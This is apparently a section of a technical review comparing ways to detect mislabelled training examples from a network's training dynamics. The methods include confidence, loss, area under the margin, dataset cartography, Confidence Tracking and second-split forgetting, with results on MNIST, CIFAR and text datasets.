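For the detection test, Baygorrea and Gomes scored every training digit using the network's outputs over the first 10, 25 or 50 epochs. Several scores ignored the given label. One was the average confidence over those epochs, where a low value was taken as a sign of a wrong label. Another, temporal variance, measured how much the class probabilities varied between epochs, and a third, prediction changes, counted how often the predicted class switched. They also used the average loss on the given label for comparison. The table shows the AUROC for symmetric noise.

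| Score | 10 epochs, 20% noise | 10 epochs, 80% noise | 50 epochs, 20% noise | 50 epochs, 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.690 | 0.605 | 0.889 | 0.587 |
| Temporal variance | 0.619 | 0.438 | 0.969 | 0.589 |
| Prediction changes | 0.554 | 0.572 | 0.928 | 0.659 |
| Loss on the given label | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.998 | 0.722 |

Confidence gives some indication of which labels are wrong. But the loss did better in every column, and over the first ten epochs it separated the two groups almost perfectly.

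Temporal variance scored 0.438, which is below 0.5 and means that the correctly labelled digits varied slightly more than the mislabelled ones. Someone who doesn't know the noise rate can't tell whether high variance is a reason to suspect a label or to trust it.

### Why the given label helps so much

Before a network memorises any labels, it cannot distinguish a mislabelled 3 from any other 3. At a noise rate of 20%, the best predictor without memorisation gives every clear 3 a confidence of 0.8, whatever its label, so ranking digits by confidence would be no better than guessing at finding the mislabelled ones. But its loss on the given label is 0.22 if the label is right and 3.81 if it is wrong.

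At a noise rate of 80%, the two losses are much closer together, at 1.61 and 2.42, so ordinary differences in how clearly digits are written can more easily give a correctly labelled digit a higher loss than a mislabelled one. This probably explains why the AUROC for the loss was slightly lower at 80% noise even in the first ten epochs.

Anyone who can run the network on its training set normally has the labels too, so there is little reason to ignore them. Baygorrea and Gomes also tested a score based on p − y, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the given label, which drives each training step. Over the first ten epochs, this score ranked the digits almost exactly as the loss did, because both depend mainly on the probability the network assigns to the given label.

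A second comparison comes from medical images, where Li and colleagues had found nearly identical entropy curves for a mislabelled mole and a hard but correctly labelled one. To tell such images apart, they made entropy positive when the network predicts the given label and negative when it doesn't, then added up the values over all epochs. A hard image often starts with negative values and later gains positive ones, while a mislabelled image mostly stays negative.

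The planted wrong labels imitated a trained classifier's confusions. Detection was measured by the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the wrong labels and raises few false alarms. The table compares ordinary and signed entropy.

| Images | Noise rate | Entropy, summed over epochs | Signed entropy, summed over epochs | Signed entropy, last epoch only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 10% | 35.3 | 47.8 | 35.7 |
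| Skin lesions | 50% | 63.7 | 79.9 | 63.2 |
| Prostate tissue | 10% | 51.8 | 73.2 | 41.7 |
| Prostate tissue | 50% | 65.9 | 81.9 | 56.9 |

Adding the sign improved detection by 12 to 21 points. Using only the last epoch removed most or all of that gain, so the label helps most when combined with a record of training.

### Why the observation window matters

A longer window made confidence a better detector at low noise and the loss a less useful one at high noise. At a noise rate of 20%, the predicted class of most mislabelled digits has not yet changed after the first ten epochs. Over the next 40, predictions for many of these digits go from confident and correct, to uncertain, to confident and wrong. The uncertain period lowers their average confidence, while the average for most correctly labelled digits stays near the maximum.

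At 80% label noise, the correctly labelled digits go through a similar period. Only a fifth of the 3s have the label "3", so the network must also fit many of these digits individually to give that label a high probability. Their average confidence is therefore similar to that of the mislabelled digits, and tracking it for more epochs doesn't help. The loss becomes a worse detector as training continues because the network fits the wrong labels, which lowers their losses. Its AUROC was 0.977 over 10 epochs, 0.846 over 25 and 0.722 over 50.

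The decline also occurs in larger networks and with human annotators' errors. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, fine-tuned image networks on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, using the set in which about 40% of labels were wrong. In a vision transformer, the AUROC of the loss fell from 0.980 after two epochs to 0.757 after 40, by which point the network predicted 99% of the wrong labels. Its prediction differed from the label on 39.5% of training images after two epochs, almost exactly the true noise rate, but on only 0.6% after 40, so by that measure the dataset looked nearly clean.

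They could still find the wrong labels in the finished network from its gradients. An example's gradient combines the features of the image with the error for its label. Fitting the label makes the gradient smaller but preserves much of its pattern across the weights. They scaled the gradients to the same size, compared each one with the average for every class, and flagged an image if relabelling it as the closest other class gave a better match. This raised the AUROC to 0.965. On text, the advantage was smaller in absolute terms. The method averaged 0.723 over nine tests, compared with 0.564 for the loss.

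So a trained network can retain evidence of the wrong labels it was trained on, even when its output probabilities barely show it. Measuring only in early epochs is simpler, but it works only if the network learns the correct labels first. Liu and Lu's modular addition networks, which used the full training set at every step, learned the wrong answers slightly earlier.

### Rising confidence and memorisation at high noise

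Baygorrea and Gomes had hoped to use statistical complexity, which is the normalised entropy of the probabilities multiplied by their normalised squared distance from an even spread. It is zero both when all classes are equally probable and when one class has a probability of 1. With ten classes, it is highest when one class has a probability of about 0.76 and the others share the rest equally. The average complexity on the training set therefore rises and then falls as a network becomes more confident.

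The table compares the epoch of the peak with the memorisation times.

| Noise rate | Epoch of peak complexity | Average confidence at the peak | 10% memorised | 50% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 | 0.74 | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| 40% | 5.7 | 0.61 | 12.0 | 20.1 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 0.58 | 11.8 | 20.9 |
| 80% | 31.8 | 0.61 | 10.3 | 23.2 |

At noise rates of 20% and 40%, the peak came before the networks had memorised much. At 60% and 80%, it came during memorisation, typically within an epoch or two of average confidence reaching 0.6. But at 60%, the peak was just as close to the epoch when the networks had memorised half the wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes concluded that, at high noise, they couldn't separate the effect of rising confidence from that of memorisation.

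There is a good reason for confidence and memorisation to rise together. At a noise rate of 80%, the best predictor without memorisation has a confidence of only 0.2, so an average confidence of 0.6 on the training set is hard to explain unless the network is fitting individual labels. At a noise rate of 20%, a network can reach 0.8 by learning to read digits, without memorising any labels. The same confidence can therefore be strong evidence of memorisation at one noise rate and no evidence at another, and people usually don't know the noise rate.

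The peak also moved when Baygorrea and Gomes recalculated the probabilities at half or twice the usual temperature. The typical shift was between 1 and 21.5 epochs, depending on the temperature and noise rate. The recalculation changed neither the predicted classes nor the memorised fraction, so the peak can't reliably mark when memorisation starts.

This made it a poor rule for when to stop training. Stopping at the peak lowered test accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points at noise rates of 20% and 40%, but by 31 points at 60% and 60 points at 80%. An existing rule, Label Wave, tracks the share of training examples whose predicted class changes between epochs. This share falls early in training and rises again as memorisation begins. Stopping near its first low point lowered test accuracy by at most 1.1 points at any of the four noise rates. Like complexity, Label Wave uses no labels,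 but it measures whether predictions change instead of how confident they are.

### Networks that have fitted all their labels

One hypothesis was that complexity would no longer distinguish clean from noisy training once networks had fitted all their labels. None of the noisy networks in the main runs fitted all their labels. Baygorrea and Gomes later trained more networks with a different optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The noisy networks in this group did fit the wrong labels, and complexity still separated them perfectly from the clean networks at epoch 200.

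When nearly all confidences are close to 1, higher complexity means slightly lower confidence. The average complexity was 0.0004 for networks trained on clean labels and 0.0039 for those trained with 20% noise. The noisy networks were also less confident on their correctly labelled digits, where the average complexity was 0.0026, so the difference doesn't identify the memorised examples.

Much of the difference came from how far training had progressed. The clean networks had fitted all their labels by about epoch 18, and the noisy ones needed well over 100 epochs. At the same epoch, the noisy networks' complexity was about 10 to 20 times as high as the clean networks', but it was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high when Baygorrea and Gomes compared networks at the same training loss. They could still tell the two kinds apart almost every time, but a researcher would need a comparable clean network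 to know what value to expect.

### When every label is wrong

With symmetric noise at 100%, the networks learned to avoid the true digit, and final test accuracy was 0.5%. When Baygorrea and Gomes redrew the labels from all ten digits or shuffled them, final test accuracy was 10.1%, about the same as guessing.

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, had shown that labels that are always wrong are enough to train a useful classifier. They designed a loss that treats the label "7" as "not a 7" and trained linear classifiers on 500 MNIST images per digit, with a quarter of them set aside for tuning. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits to choose from, but 56% to 59% with ten, since ruling out one digit then leaves nine possibilities. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks made wrong predictions from the same kind of labels because they used an ordinary loss,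 which treats the wrong label as the right answer.

The test predictions contained about as much information about the true digit as one would expect. On a scale where perfect knowledge of the digit is 1, they scored 0.040, compared with 0.002 when the labels were redrawn or shuffled. A network that always avoids the true digit and chooses evenly among the other nine would score ln(10/9)/ln(10), or 0.046.

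The labels unrelated to the images were also harder to memorise. By epoch 200, the networks had fitted 86% of the redrawn labels that were wrong and 88% of the shuffled ones, compared with 96% under symmetric noise. In Rabin and colleagues' method-naming task at 100% noise, as under symmetric noise, the labels still carried information about the inputs that the networks could learn, because every replacement name differed from the original. Their "100% noise" curve therefore isn't a baseline for pure memorisation.

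### Pair noise and other variations

Baygorrea and Gomes planned another 280 runs after seeing the main results, so these runs are exploratory. Symmetric noise gave much the same results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, as on digits. Changes to the optimiser, step size and weight decay also made little difference.

Under pair noise, by contrast, the complexity peak came within the first two epochs at every noise rate, with no clear tendency to come later as noise increased. The uncorrected memorised fraction was also misleading. It reached 0.1 at epoch 9.2 with 10% noise but at epoch 1.8 with 40% noise, because more of the early matches were due to chance at the higher rate. The chance correction moved these times to epochs 9.7 and 6.9. The version of the memorisation term that uses only predicted classes reached 0.1 at about epoch 11 at every noise rate.

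### One small architecture

All 369 networks had the same two hidden layers, and both datasets consist of small, simple images. Baygorrea and Gomes planted every wrong label at random within each true class. They didn't test convolutional networks, language models or annotators' mistakes, and they didn't compare their results with memorisation scores based on leaving examples out. The detection figures may be very different where correctly labelled examples are more ambiguous than MNIST digits.

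The link between training gradients and memorisation does extend to larger networks. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric label noise, and also used CIFAR-10N. They measured the effective rank of the gradients in the last layer, roughly the number of different directions in which the training examples push the weights. The rank rose while the networks memorised wrong labels and fell once they had fitted them. Its peak averaged 29 with clean labels and 97 at a noise rate of 60%.

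At the peak, they ranked images by how much the effective rank would fall without them. In the experiments with planted noise, 69% to 96% of the top 100 had wrong labels, as did 94% on CIFAR-10N. These gradients depend on p − y and therefore on the given label. The result supports using the label during training, but it doesn't test whether confidence alone would work in such networks.

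## Photographs and text labelled by people: following confidence in the given label

Baygorrea and Gomes could find planted errors among handwritten digits because most digits are easy to read and the wrong labels were random. With photographs or text labelled by people, a network can assign a low probability to an example's given label because the label is wrong, the example is of a rare kind, or the example is hard to classify. Several groups have tried to separate these cases by tracking this probability through training.

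### How people mislabel small photographs

Much of this work uses the datasets from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, for which paid online workers relabelled the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and each of the three sets of labels disagrees with the official labels on 17% to 18% of the images. Taking the majority vote lowers the noise rate to 9%. The version with 40% wrong labels uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, so its error rate is about twice that of a single worker.

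The labelling mistakes depend on what an image looks like. The researchers used a network trained on clean labels to divide the images of each true class into five groups of similar appearance. Some groups received particular wrong labels much more often than others, and chance could not explain the differences. Artificial labels with the same overall rates of confusion between classes showed no such pattern.

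Some of the "mistakes" in the CIFAR-100 version are debatable. For photographs of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man".

Human errors also reduced test accuracy more than artificial ones. An ordinary network trained on the 40% version of CIFAR-10 classified 77.7% of the clean test images correctly, 9 percentage points less than when trained on artificial labels with the same confusion rates. On CIFAR-100 the difference was only 1.2 points.

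### Are human errors easier to memorise?

The same paper reports that networks memorise more easily when they train on human labels than on artificial ones. It counts an image as memorised if the network gives any class a probability above 0.95. A dog labelled "frog" therefore counts as memorised if the network confidently classifies it as a dog, even though the network has not fitted the wrong label. The paper separates these cases by plotting correct and wrong predictions separately, but a confident wrong prediction can still come from a pattern rather than memorisation.

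Human labelling errors supply such patterns. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of deer, and 100 of the deer look like horses. Annotators labelled 60 of those 100 "horse" and all the other deer "deer". A network that has memorised nothing could learn to answer "horse" for every deer that looks like a horse. It would then predict the given wrong label for all 60 mislabelled deer, so its memorised fraction would be 100%. Baygorrea and Gomes's correction for chance matches would leave the figure at 100%, because it uses error rates for a whole class and cannot detect a pattern within one.

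The deer labelled "horse" in Lim and colleagues' experiment were a real case of this. Human errors may therefore seem easier to memorise partly because the network is learning a pattern. Annotators also tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and a network needs to change less to switch its answer on those than on clear photographs.

### Two measures from 2020

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, described each training example by the mean and the standard deviation of its given-label probability over E epochs:

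μ = (1/E) · Σₑ pₑ(given label | x)

σ = √[(1/E) · Σₑ (pₑ(given label | x) − μ)²]

"Dataset Cartography" calls μ, the mean probability of the given label over training epochs, "confidence", even though the given label may not be the one the model finds most probable. It calls σ, the standard deviation of that probability, "variability", and plots μ against σ to map the dataset. Easy examples have a high μ and a small σ, and hard ones have a low μ and a small σ. Examples with a large σ are "ambiguous".

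In the same year, Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, proposed a measure based on logits. The margin at epoch t is the given label's logit minus the largest of the others, and the area under the margin is its average over T epochs:

AUM = (1/T) · Σₜ [z_given(t) − largest other logit(t)]

The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities, so the margin can also be calculated from probabilities. The table tracks three invented photographs, all labelled "dog". Each cell gives the probability of "dog", followed by that of the most probable other label, which is "cat" for the two real dogs and "bird" for the mislabelled bird.

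| Epoch | Easy dog | Hard dog | Bird labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.05 | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.23, 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.95, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.65 |
| **Mean given-label probability** | **0.82** | **0.23** | **0.23** |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.17** | **0.11** | **0.02** |
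| **Area under the margin** | **2.68** | **−0.73** | **−0.76** |
| **Mean loss** | **0.22** | **1.59** | **1.47** |

All the averages separate the easy dog from the other two. But the hard dog and the mislabelled bird have the same mean probability and nearly the same area under the margin, and the hard dog has the higher loss. Removing the example with the highest loss would therefore discard the hard dog, which is correctly labelled, instead of the mislabelled bird.

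### Checking the maps by hand

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested their measures on text with RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. In the WinoGrande dataset, the task is to choose which of two words fills a blank in a sentence. In the SNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Researchers flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained the model. Most of the flipped examples moved to the low-confidence end of the map. A simple classifier that used only mean confidence in the given label separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly on a balanced test set. But the researchers had flipped only examples that the model found easy, so these errors should have been unusually easy to spot.

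The researchers then applied the classifier to the original labels, and two of them relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples without seeing the existing labels.

| Dataset | Examples flagged | Flagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous | Unflagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 31 of 40,000 | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 15,000 of 500,000 | 76% | 4% |

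Most of the flagged examples needed attention, but the method missed many more. If the samples were representative, SNLI would have about 11,000 flagged problem examples and 19,000 unflagged ones, and WinoGrande would have about 20 flagged and 5,000 unflagged. These estimates are rough because the researchers checked at most 50 examples of each kind per dataset.

A low mean also reflects disagreement among people. Among the SNLI examples that five people labelled, the model's mean probability for the given label tended to be low where the annotators disagreed. Removing all such examples would discard many that are useful for training. A model trained on only the hardest third of WinoGrande got 87.2% right on a related test from another source, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the full dataset, though it did slightly worse on WinoGrande itself.

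### A class that does not exist

Pleiss and colleagues set a cutoff for flagging images in the ranking by moving a random share of the training images into an invented extra class. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them, so the images should behave like mislabelled ones. The method flags every other image whose area under the margin is below the 99th percentile for the relabelled images. Training stops before the network memorises much, and a second run, with a different set of relabelled images, checks those relabelled in the first.

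On a 50-class subset of WebVision, whose labels come from web searches, the method removed 17.8% of the images, and retraining on the rest cut the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, it removed 13% of the images, and retraining cut the error from 33.0% to 31.8%.

The method failed when wrong labels were frequent and systematic. Suppose 40% of the birds in a ten-class dataset are labelled "dog", and one image in eleven goes into the invented class. A network that memorises nothing would give a typical bird probabilities of 0.55 for "bird", 0.36 for "dog" and 0.09 for the invented class. The margin is then −0.41 for a bird labelled "dog" and −1.79 for a bird in the invented class, so the cutoff is too low to flag the mislabelled bird. If the same amount of noise were spread over nine wrong classes, the mislabelled bird's margin would be −2.60, and the method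 would flag it. In Pleiss and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, cleaning the data lowered the error only from 43.7% to 41.3% with 40% systematic noise, but from 43.3% to 12.5% with random noise.

### Training a second network to read the curves

A network can also learn to recognise the signs of a wrong label. *Learning from Training Dynamics* planted wrong labels in CIFAR-100, trained a classifier on it, and recorded the probability the classifier assigned to each image's given label after every epoch. The paper then trained a small LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, to tell from this record whether a label was wrong.

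The LSTM also worked on datasets it had not been trained on. Removing the images it flagged raised test accuracy from 78.6% to 81.4% on WebVision and from 64.2% to 68.2% on a set of clothing photographs. Using the area under the margin to flag images instead gave accuracies of 80.2% and 66.5%. An analysis of three mislabelled images suggested that the LSTM relied mostly on the first half of training but also used the second half.

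Which measure leads to higher accuracy depends on how researchers use them. In later tests on the 40% version of CIFAR-10, the LSTM led to 84.5% accuracy and the original area-under-the-margin method to 80.7%. But the margin method reached 86.2% when the researchers recalculated the margins and reselected the training images after each epoch.

### Confidence Tracking

Those tests come from *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, in which Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at which way the probabilities move. They trained an 18-layer image network on the 40% version of CIFAR-10 and selected images whose average loss over the first 30 epochs was above 1.2. Among correctly labelled dogs in this group, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class. Among cats labelled "dog", the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" both rose, but "cat" rose slightly faster.

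For each training image and each class c other than the given label, they record the gap

d_c(t) = p_given(t) − p_c(t)

after every epoch. The image passes as correctly labelled if all of these gaps tend to rise. To decide whether a gap is rising, they use the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs:

S = (number of pairs in which the later gap is larger) − (number in which it is smaller)

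With n epochs and no trend, S has mean 0 and variance n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. The test statistic is Z = (S − 1)/√variance when S is positive and (S + 1)/√variance when it is negative. In the main experiments, Z had to exceed 2.33 for every rival class. If a gap has no trend, its Z exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time.

In the invented example, the hard dog's gap to "cat" goes from −0.40 through −0.30, −0.25 and −0.10 to 0.05. It is larger at the later epoch in all ten pairs of epochs, so S is 10 and Z is 2.20. The mislabelled bird's gap to "bird" falls from −0.10 to −0.40, which gives a Z of −2.20. The two images had the same mean probability but have opposite trends. With only five epochs, even a gap that rises every time cannot pass the test, but Pan and colleagues waited for 30. With 30 epochs, a gap can pass if it is larger at the later epoch in about 65% of the pairs.

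### Why direction can separate images with the same loss

An image's loss depends on how unusual it looks as well as on its label. A dog photographed from an odd angle resembles few other dogs, so training on other dogs raises its "dog" probability only slowly, and its loss stays high. If a photograph of a bird is mislabelled, training on other birds mainly raises its "bird" probability rather than the probability of the label it was given.

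Pan and colleagues measured how each training batch pushed predictions towards each class by comparing the batch's gradient with the gradient that would raise that class's probability. For mislabelled images, the batches pushed predictions towards the true class early in training and towards the given label later, the same shift that Ren and colleagues had described.

Averages over many images can hide the overlap between hard and mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues found that the average entropy of predictions fell steadily for correctly labelled images and stayed high for mislabelled ones, but a single hard image could look just like a mislabelled one.

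### Results against selection by loss

Pan and colleagues added their test to four existing methods for choosing which images to train on. GMM fits two bell curves to the losses and keeps the images that probably belong to the curve with the lower losses. FINE compares the network's internal representation of an image with the typical one for its class. AUM uses the area under the margin. DIST keeps an image if the probability the network gives its label exceeds a running average of the network's confidence on that image.

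Each network trained on all the data for 30 epochs, then only on the images that the existing method or Confidence Tracking had selected. The selection changed after every epoch. The table gives accuracy on clean test images after training on human labels, about 40% of which were wrong.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with Confidence Tracking | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with Confidence Tracking |
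|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | – | 52.8% | – |
| GMM (loss) | 86.6% | 87.3% | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| FINE | 80.1% | 84.2% | 56.9% | 58.5% |
| AUM | 86.2% | 87.3% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| DIST | 86.4% | 87.0% | 61.0% | 62.2% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the existing methods. Confidence Tracking adds 0.3 to 4.1 points. It was never used alone in these experiments, so they don't show how well it would do by itself.

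On CIFAR-100, selection by loss kept 72.8% of the correctly labelled images, and 89.5% of the images it kept were correctly labelled. With Confidence Tracking, these figures were 84.6% and 87.0%, or about 3,200 more correctly labelled images and 1,100 more mislabelled ones. Roughly three-quarters of the net addition was correctly labelled, compared with about a third of the images that selection by loss had rejected. The direction in which confidence changes therefore contains information about the label that the loss does not.

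The benefit was often smaller under random noise, and DIST's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly. Pan and colleagues explain that random errors push the network in unrelated directions, so it fits them late and their losses stay high. Systematic errors reinforce one another, so the network fits them sooner. When many trucks are labelled "automobile", for example, their losses start to overlap with those of hard but correctly labelled images.

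Selection can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, selection by loss lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 92.9%, presumably because it discarded useful images. Confidence Tracking raised it to 93.5%.

Test accuracy measures detection only indirectly. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), which covers CIFAR-10N and two collections of web images, uses the share of wrong labels that a detector misses as a guide to how well it could clean a dataset. This assumes that someone corrects every flagged label, but according to the paper, relabelling is often imperfect in practice and may leave errors uncorrected or introduce new ones.

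### When the direction misleads

The result of Confidence Tracking depends on when the test is run. Suppose the network then memorises the mislabelled bird, and its gap to "bird" over the next seven epochs is −0.20, 0.10, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. Z over all twelve epochs is 2.95, so the test accepts the wrong label. Pan and colleagues avoid this by starting to remove images before the network has memorised many labels. When they did this, the pushes towards wrong labels remained weaker for most of training.

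When a network fits wrong labels within the first few epochs, leaving no early period to observe, Pan and colleagues suggest recording predictions several times per epoch. More frequent recording wouldn't help with networks like Liu and Lu's, which fitted wrong answers before correct ones.

The true class must also be the most common label. Pan and colleagues state this as a condition on the dataset, but when people make the labelling errors, a class can meet the condition even if a group within it does not. In the example of the 100 horse-like deer, 60 have the label "horse", so training on the other images in the group moves the network's prediction for a mislabelled deer towards its wrong label. Its gaps would probably rise, while those of a correctly labelled deer in the group would fall.

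### Forgetting on a second set

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) tested how long a network retains wrong labels after memorising them. They split a training set into two random halves, trained a network on the first half until it predicted every given label, and then continued training it on the second half alone. The forgetting time of a first-half example is the first epoch of this second stage after which the network never again predicts the example's given label.

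A mislabelled bird from the first half no longer takes part in training, but the second half contains many correctly labelled birds, which push its prediction back towards "bird". A dog of a rare breed has few similar examples in the second half, so little pushes its prediction either way, and the network forgets it slowly. Examples of a common but hard kind have many similar examples with the same label, and the network tends to remember them. Maini and colleagues proved this order for a simplified linear classifier. In the limit, the first half has no effect on that classifier, so its prediction for a first-half example is the same as if it had never trained on it. Measuring forgetting is therefore similar to Feldman and Zhang's comparison of networks trained with and without an example, but takes less compute.

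In the experiments, 10% of the labels in both halves were randomly chosen wrong labels. Maini and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for forgetting time on CIFAR-10, against 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the first stage. That range omits their result for the given-label probability added up over the first stage, which was 0.947, slightly better than forgetting time.

| Dataset | Epoch learned | Number of epochs predicted correctly | Summed given-label probability | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
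|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

"Correctly" here means matching the given label. On CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network predicted that label also worked better than forgetting time. Combining learning and forgetting worked at least as well as any single measure on all four datasets, which suggests that the two stages provide partly different information.

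Forgetting time has a clearer advantage when the aim is to find out why an example is hard. Maini and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and mislabelled 10% of each. Many correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as mislabelled images, but the network forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. In another test, they made some kinds of image up to 16 times rarer than others. The rare kinds took longer to learn, but rarity had little effect on forgetting time.

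The method also found wrong labels in text. Maini and colleagues trained a language model on film reviews labelled positive or negative. They list ten sentences that the model had forgotten by the third epoch of the second stage, and all ten had the wrong label; "Lacks depth", for example, was labelled positive.

If the step size in the second stage is very small, a large network can learn the second half without forgetting anything from the first, and if the step size is very large, training can break down. With reasonable settings, forgetting times from different random starts had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times.

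Repeated human errors are a harder problem. If the same annotators labelled both halves, the second half also contains horse-like deer labelled "horse". Training on them would reinforce the wrong label, so the network might never forget the mislabelled deer from the first half. In that case, its prediction wouldn't depend on having trained on those particular deer, so by the strict definition it would not have memorised them.
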